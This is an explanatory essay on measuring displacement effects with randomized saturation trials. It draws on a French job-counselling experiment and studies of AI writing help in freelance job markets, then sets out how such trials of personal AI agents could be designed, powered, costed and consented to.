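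Suppose, with invented numbers, that 23% of job seekers in towns without counsellors find work within eight months. In another town with 1,000 job seekers, counsellors help a randomly chosen half. Of those they help, 25% find work in that time, compared with 21% of the rest. An ordinary trial inside this town would show a gain of four percentage points. But 125 people in the helped half and 105 in the other half make 230, the same number as would have found work without counsellors, so the counselling only moved ten jobs from the unhelped half to the helped half.

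Now suppose the figures had been 27% and 23%. The ordinary trial would again show a four-point difference, but this time 250 more people would have jobs and nobody would have lost one. The trial can't distinguish the two cases because its control group lives in the same town as the people it helps. In the notation for a person's outcome with or without help, Y(1,½) − Y(0,½) is four points in both cases, but Y(0,½) − Y(0,0), the effect on people without help, is −2 points in the first case and zero in the second. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with towns where nobody got help.

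### The French experiment

The French government paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been out of steady work for at least six months. Each graduate got workshops on CVs and interviews and a personal caseworker, whom they were supposed to meet every week. An agency received 25% of its fee for enrolling someone, 40% when that person signed a job contract for at least six months, and the remaining 35% if they were still employed six months later.

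In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested the programme in 235 local labour markets. They grouped these into 47 sets of five similar areas and, within each set, randomly assigned saturations (the share of job seekers selected to be offered help) of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They then drew names from the official lists of job seekers. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months later and had not reported being in work at the start. It counts a job as long-term if the contract is permanent or lasts at least six months.

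| Effect on the chance of a long-term job after eight months (percentage points) | People offered help, compared with others in the same area | People not offered help, compared with untouched areas |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| Men | +3.7 | −4.3 |
| Women | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Weak labour markets | +6.6 | −7.7 |
| All other labour markets | +1.5 | −0.9 |

In areas without the programme, about 38% of people had a long-term job by then. An offer of help raised that share by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent 2.5-point gain came from worse results among people in the programme areas who were not offered help.

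The evidence of a loss is weaker for the whole sample than for some groups. The whole-sample estimate of −2.1 is significant only at the 10% level, and the losses for women and for stronger labour markets could easily be chance. Crépon and colleagues had not expected men and women to differ and couldn't explain why they did. The result for weak markets deserves more trust because their economic model predicted it. Job-search help can fill jobs that would have stayed empty when employers struggle to find workers, but when jobs are scarce it mostly moves one applicant ahead of another. The weak markets were areas with above-median unemployment, and the result covers people who joined in the spring and early summer of 2008 and were still looking when the recession hit.

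Low take-up explains why even the people with an offer gained so little. Only 43% of them enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimate that enrolling raised a person's chance of a long-term job by 3.6 points compared with an untouched area, though this estimate too is compatible with zero. If people who turned down the offer lost 2.1 points, like others without a caseworker, the average effect of an offer is

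0.43 × 3.6 − 0.57 × 2.1 ≈ 0.35 points

J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, draws the same lesson in its summary of the experiment. People who set up an AI agent but hardly use it could be in a similar position, because they would face competition from other people's agents while getting little help from their own.

### More help, more displacement?

If job seekers who get help displace others, the loss should grow with the share of job seekers offered help. The estimates follow that pattern. People without an offer lost 1.2 points in areas where 25% were offered help, 2.6 where 50% were and 3.9 where 75% were. But the standard errors range from 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the true loss could be the same at all three levels.

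The experiment had little power to detect a trend across saturations because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of jobs. Offering help to 75% of the graduates instead of 25% therefore raised the share of young job seekers who were offered it by just 9.5 percentage points. With 43% take-up, the share who had a caseworker rose by about four points.

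The areas where every eligible graduate was offered help come closest to showing the effect of full deployment. Graduates there were 2.0 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in untouched areas, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to +4.7. This estimate is more favorable than the overall result, but it leaves out some of the people most likely to have lost out on jobs. Because every eligible graduate in these areas was offered help, any outsider they displaced was older, less educated or more recently unemployed, and Crépon and colleagues had no data on such people.

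### What the programme bought

By 12 months, people who had not been offered the counselling had caught up, and there was still no sign of a benefit 20 months after the start. The counselling had helped some people find work a few months sooner, mostly on fixed-term contracts, but those contracts did not lead to additional permanent jobs.

Counselling cost €585 more per person than the ordinary public service. Compared only with their neighbours, participants were 5.7 points more likely to have a long-term job, so €100,000 would seem to get 9.7 more people into work by the eighth month. Crépon and colleagues then included the losses among people who were not counselled. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme. But the same areas had 2,300 other eligible people, whose chance of having a long-term job fell by 2.1 points, or 48 jobs. On these figures the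 programme destroyed more jobs than it created, but the researchers warn against taking the negative total seriously because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero or a modest gain.

Displacement also isn't universal. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on those it didn't help, and a Danish evaluation that found hints of a large one. Neither evaluation randomised the share of people helped in each place. The French result comes from graduates around the start of a severe recession. It shows that a standard trial can badly overstate what a programme achieves, but not how much to adjust the results of other trials.

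### Writing help for half a million job seekers

Few trials of AI help with job applications include a comparison market where nobody received the help. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment in one online market for freelance work, where 480,948 people began to register between 8 June and 14 July 2021. A randomly chosen half wrote their profiles, which serve as CVs, with software that underlined errors and suggested corrections. Unlike ChatGPT, the software could not write a profile for them.

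The analysis covers the 194,700 people who finished a profile and got the platform's approval. In the following month, employers hired 3.09% of those without the software and 3.34% of those with it, a relative increase of 8% (confidence interval 3% to 13%). The two groups sent the same number of applications and asked for similar pay, so the difference probably came from how employers reacted to the profiles. The software made the most corrections for the weakest spellers.

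Employers might value good writing because it makes an applicant's skills easier to see, or because it is a sign of ability. If it were mainly a sign of ability, software that improved applicants' spelling should have led employers to hire worse workers. Van Inwegen and colleagues found no evidence of this. Employers privately rated workers from both groups about 8.84 out of 10 on average. However, the experiment could reliably detect a decline only if the extra people hired were at least 0.2 standard deviations worse, so it can't rule out a smaller one.

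The difference of 0.25 percentage points amounts to about 240 extra newcomers with jobs, and the experiment can't show where those jobs came from. If they all came from newcomers without the software, the software raised its users' chance of being hired by only about 0.12 points and lowered the others' chance by the same amount, as in the invented town. Van Inwegen and colleagues think displacement was small, because newcomers compete mainly with established freelancers. This is plausible, since on Freelancer.com, a similar site, people who had not yet been hired there sent only about 13% of the applications for coding jobs before ChatGPT. If they are right, the 8% estimate is roughly correct for newcomers, but any losses fell on established freelancers, who weren't in the experiment. In a revised version of the paper, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) (van Inwegen now publishes as Wiles)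 say their results describe only a "partial equilibrium", which leaves out how the rest of the market adjusts.

### When every letter looks tailored

The software in that experiment corrected people's own sentences, but a chatbot can write an entire letter for a particular job, and anybody can use one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened on Freelancer.com, where applicants for small coding jobs send a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

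They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely the proposal addressed the advertised job. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
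| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of being hired for a score three points higher | 30–40% | about 10% |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal took effort. The average applicant spent only a minute and a half reading the advertisement and writing, but those who spent longer sent better proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how much effort an applicant had made, so they judged it by the proposal. In April 2023 the site added a button that wrote proposals. Those proposals scored 11.9 on average, and the ones applicants spent less time on scored higher. By 2024 a hired applicant's score no longer predicted how the job would turn out, although the time they had spent still did.

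These findings come from real applications, but they compare one period with another, and ChatGPT changed programming as well as letter-writing. The number of applications per job may also have doubled for reasons unrelated to AI. The timing supports Galdin and Silbert's explanation, because proposal scores jumped when the site introduced the button and employers' interest in them fell soon after ChatGPT came out.

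The figures on who loses come from a model. Galdin and Silbert could not observe ability, so they inferred it from the prices applicants asked and the time they spent before ChatGPT existed. They then simulated the same market without informative letters:

- Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.
- Able workers who needed high pay to make a job worthwhile lost most, with a fall of 24%.
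- Average pay fell by 5%, and workers' total benefit by 4%, even though they no longer had to spend time on letters.
- Employers came out slightly ahead, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

The simulation assumes that letters carry no information, but real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also leaves out any help that AI gives people with the job itself. Its results are therefore best read as an estimate of how much letters used to benefit able workers, not as a count of who lost work after 2022.

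The two studies don't contradict each other. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com would pay more for an applicant whose letter showed that they had read the advertisement, but not detectably more for good English or a list of relevant skills. A spelling checker can't add that evidence to a letter. The studies also differ in how many applicants had help. In 2021 half of one month's newcomers had the spelling checker, but most applicants in the market didn't. By 2024 an employer had to assume that any letter might come from a machine, including one that a careful applicant had spent an hour writing. That applicant may never have used a chatbot, and would have no way of knowing that other people's use of chatbots had made the hour's work worthless.

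### Finding places to test an agent

A saturation trial of a life-managing AI would need places that have little effect on each other. Crépon and colleagues could treat each employment area as a separate market because only 17% of eligible young people who found jobs had to move for them. For an AI agent, the right unit depends on the outcome being studied. Towns suit a study of doctors' appointments, restaurant tables and traffic, a firm suits one of meetings and email, and a university could test how agents share study rooms. None of these units works for a national helpline. If agents in the treated towns tie up the line, callers from untreated towns wait just as long, so comparing the towns would show no harm.

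A similar trial of life-managing AI would also need control areas where nobody gets the help until the trial ends. In the summer of 2008 the French ministry launched another counselling programme, which began to enrol people from the control groups, and the researchers had to leave out the last of their monthly cohorts. Any adult in the United States can already install Muse, so no American town could serve as a control area. A company could still randomise access to something it has not yet released, or randomise its price. For example, during the two months when only $100 subscribers had Dots, OpenAI could have opened them to $20 subscribers in randomly chosen cities.

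But ChatGPT's subscribers are a minority almost everywhere, and the French researchers had the same difficulty with graduates. If 8% of a city's adults subscribe and half of those accept a dot, even a release to every subscriber reaches a saturation of only 4%. Firms and universities can reach much higher levels by giving everyone an agent. The trial should include several saturation levels because a low one alone can mislead, as with the simulated traffic warning.

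### Measuring what happens to non-users

Researchers should list the people to survey before anyone gets an agent, using a source such as the electoral roll or the staff directory, because a developer's own records contain only its customers. In the treated towns, the useful comparison group is the people who were randomly assigned not to receive an offer. Using people who turned down an offer would bring back volunteer bias.

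Some of the people affected, such as receptionists who answer agents' calls and shop owners who process agents' refund claims, would not appear on any list of customers, either as users or as competitors. A trial could survey them too, and could use existing figures, such as the wait for an appointment or the time callers spend on hold. The French researchers lacked data on older and less educated job seekers because their trial followed only people who were eligible for help.

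The number of towns matters more than the number of people. If *k* towns are untouched, *k* have agents, and researchers survey *m* non-users in each, the standard error of the difference in non-users' average outcome is

√[2 × (*b*² + *w*²/*m*) ÷ *k*]

where *b* is the standard deviation of true averages between towns and *w* the standard deviation between people in the same town. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly free time has *b* = 0.5 hours and *w* = 8 hours. With 20 towns of each kind and 500 people surveyed in each, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.54 hours. Surveying ten times as many people improves this only to 0.45. Doubling the number of towns improves it to 0.38. Grouping similar towns before randomising, as Crépon and colleagues did, helps by reducing *b*.

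At $20 a month, giving agents to half the adults in 20 towns of 10,000 adults each would cost $12 million for six months, and 20,000 surveys at $50 each would add $1 million. If only 43% of people accepted the offer, as in France, the subscriptions would cost about $5 million, but only 21% of adults would have an agent instead of 50%. A developer would pay for computing power rather than the retail price, and in a staged release it would have supplied most of the agents anyway. Delaying the full release might cost it more than the trial, especially if a rival launched in every town at once.

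Six months may also be too short, because the French gain had disappeared by the end of a year, and shops and clinics would need time to respond to agents. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) suggests running two-stage experiments in sequence to see how the effects on others change.

Statisticians are still improving the analysis. A common shortcut is to test first for effects on untreated people and, if the test finds none, to analyse the rest as an ordinary trial. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* develops a way to account for the first step when carrying out the second. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests that can address a question closer to a regulator's. Researchers set a limit in advance, such as an extra half-hour a week on hold, and test whether the effect on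 every untreated person stays within it. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that at least one person's effect exceeds the limit, but failing to reject it doesn't prove that every effect is within the limit, particularly when there are few towns.

### Consent from people who never use the agent

A trial also affects its users' neighbours, who can't consent one by one as users can. If half a town gets agents, the other half will encounter those agents on the phone and in the queue for appointments, whether or not they agreed to the trial. Requiring every resident's consent would let any one of them stop it.

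A trial deliberately concentrates agents in certain places, so residents there could face a saturation that the rest of the country won't reach for years, or ever. Researchers also want information about non-users, which a launch doesn't require. A developer could still argue that it needs no more permission for a trial than for a launch, since a launch exposes the same people to the same agents without measuring the effects. This is a good argument for measuring, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a trial goes ahead.

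A body that represents the residents, such as a town council or a student union, could decide about the exposure. In a firm, the staff's representatives should decide, because employees may find it hard to refuse an agent that their manager wants them to have. Ordinary individual consent still works for the information. Nobody has to answer a survey, and researchers can use waiting times without knowing who waited. The trial would also need an independent group with the power to stop it, a limit on harm to non-users that the group sets before the start, and a complaints phone number that people can use without an account.
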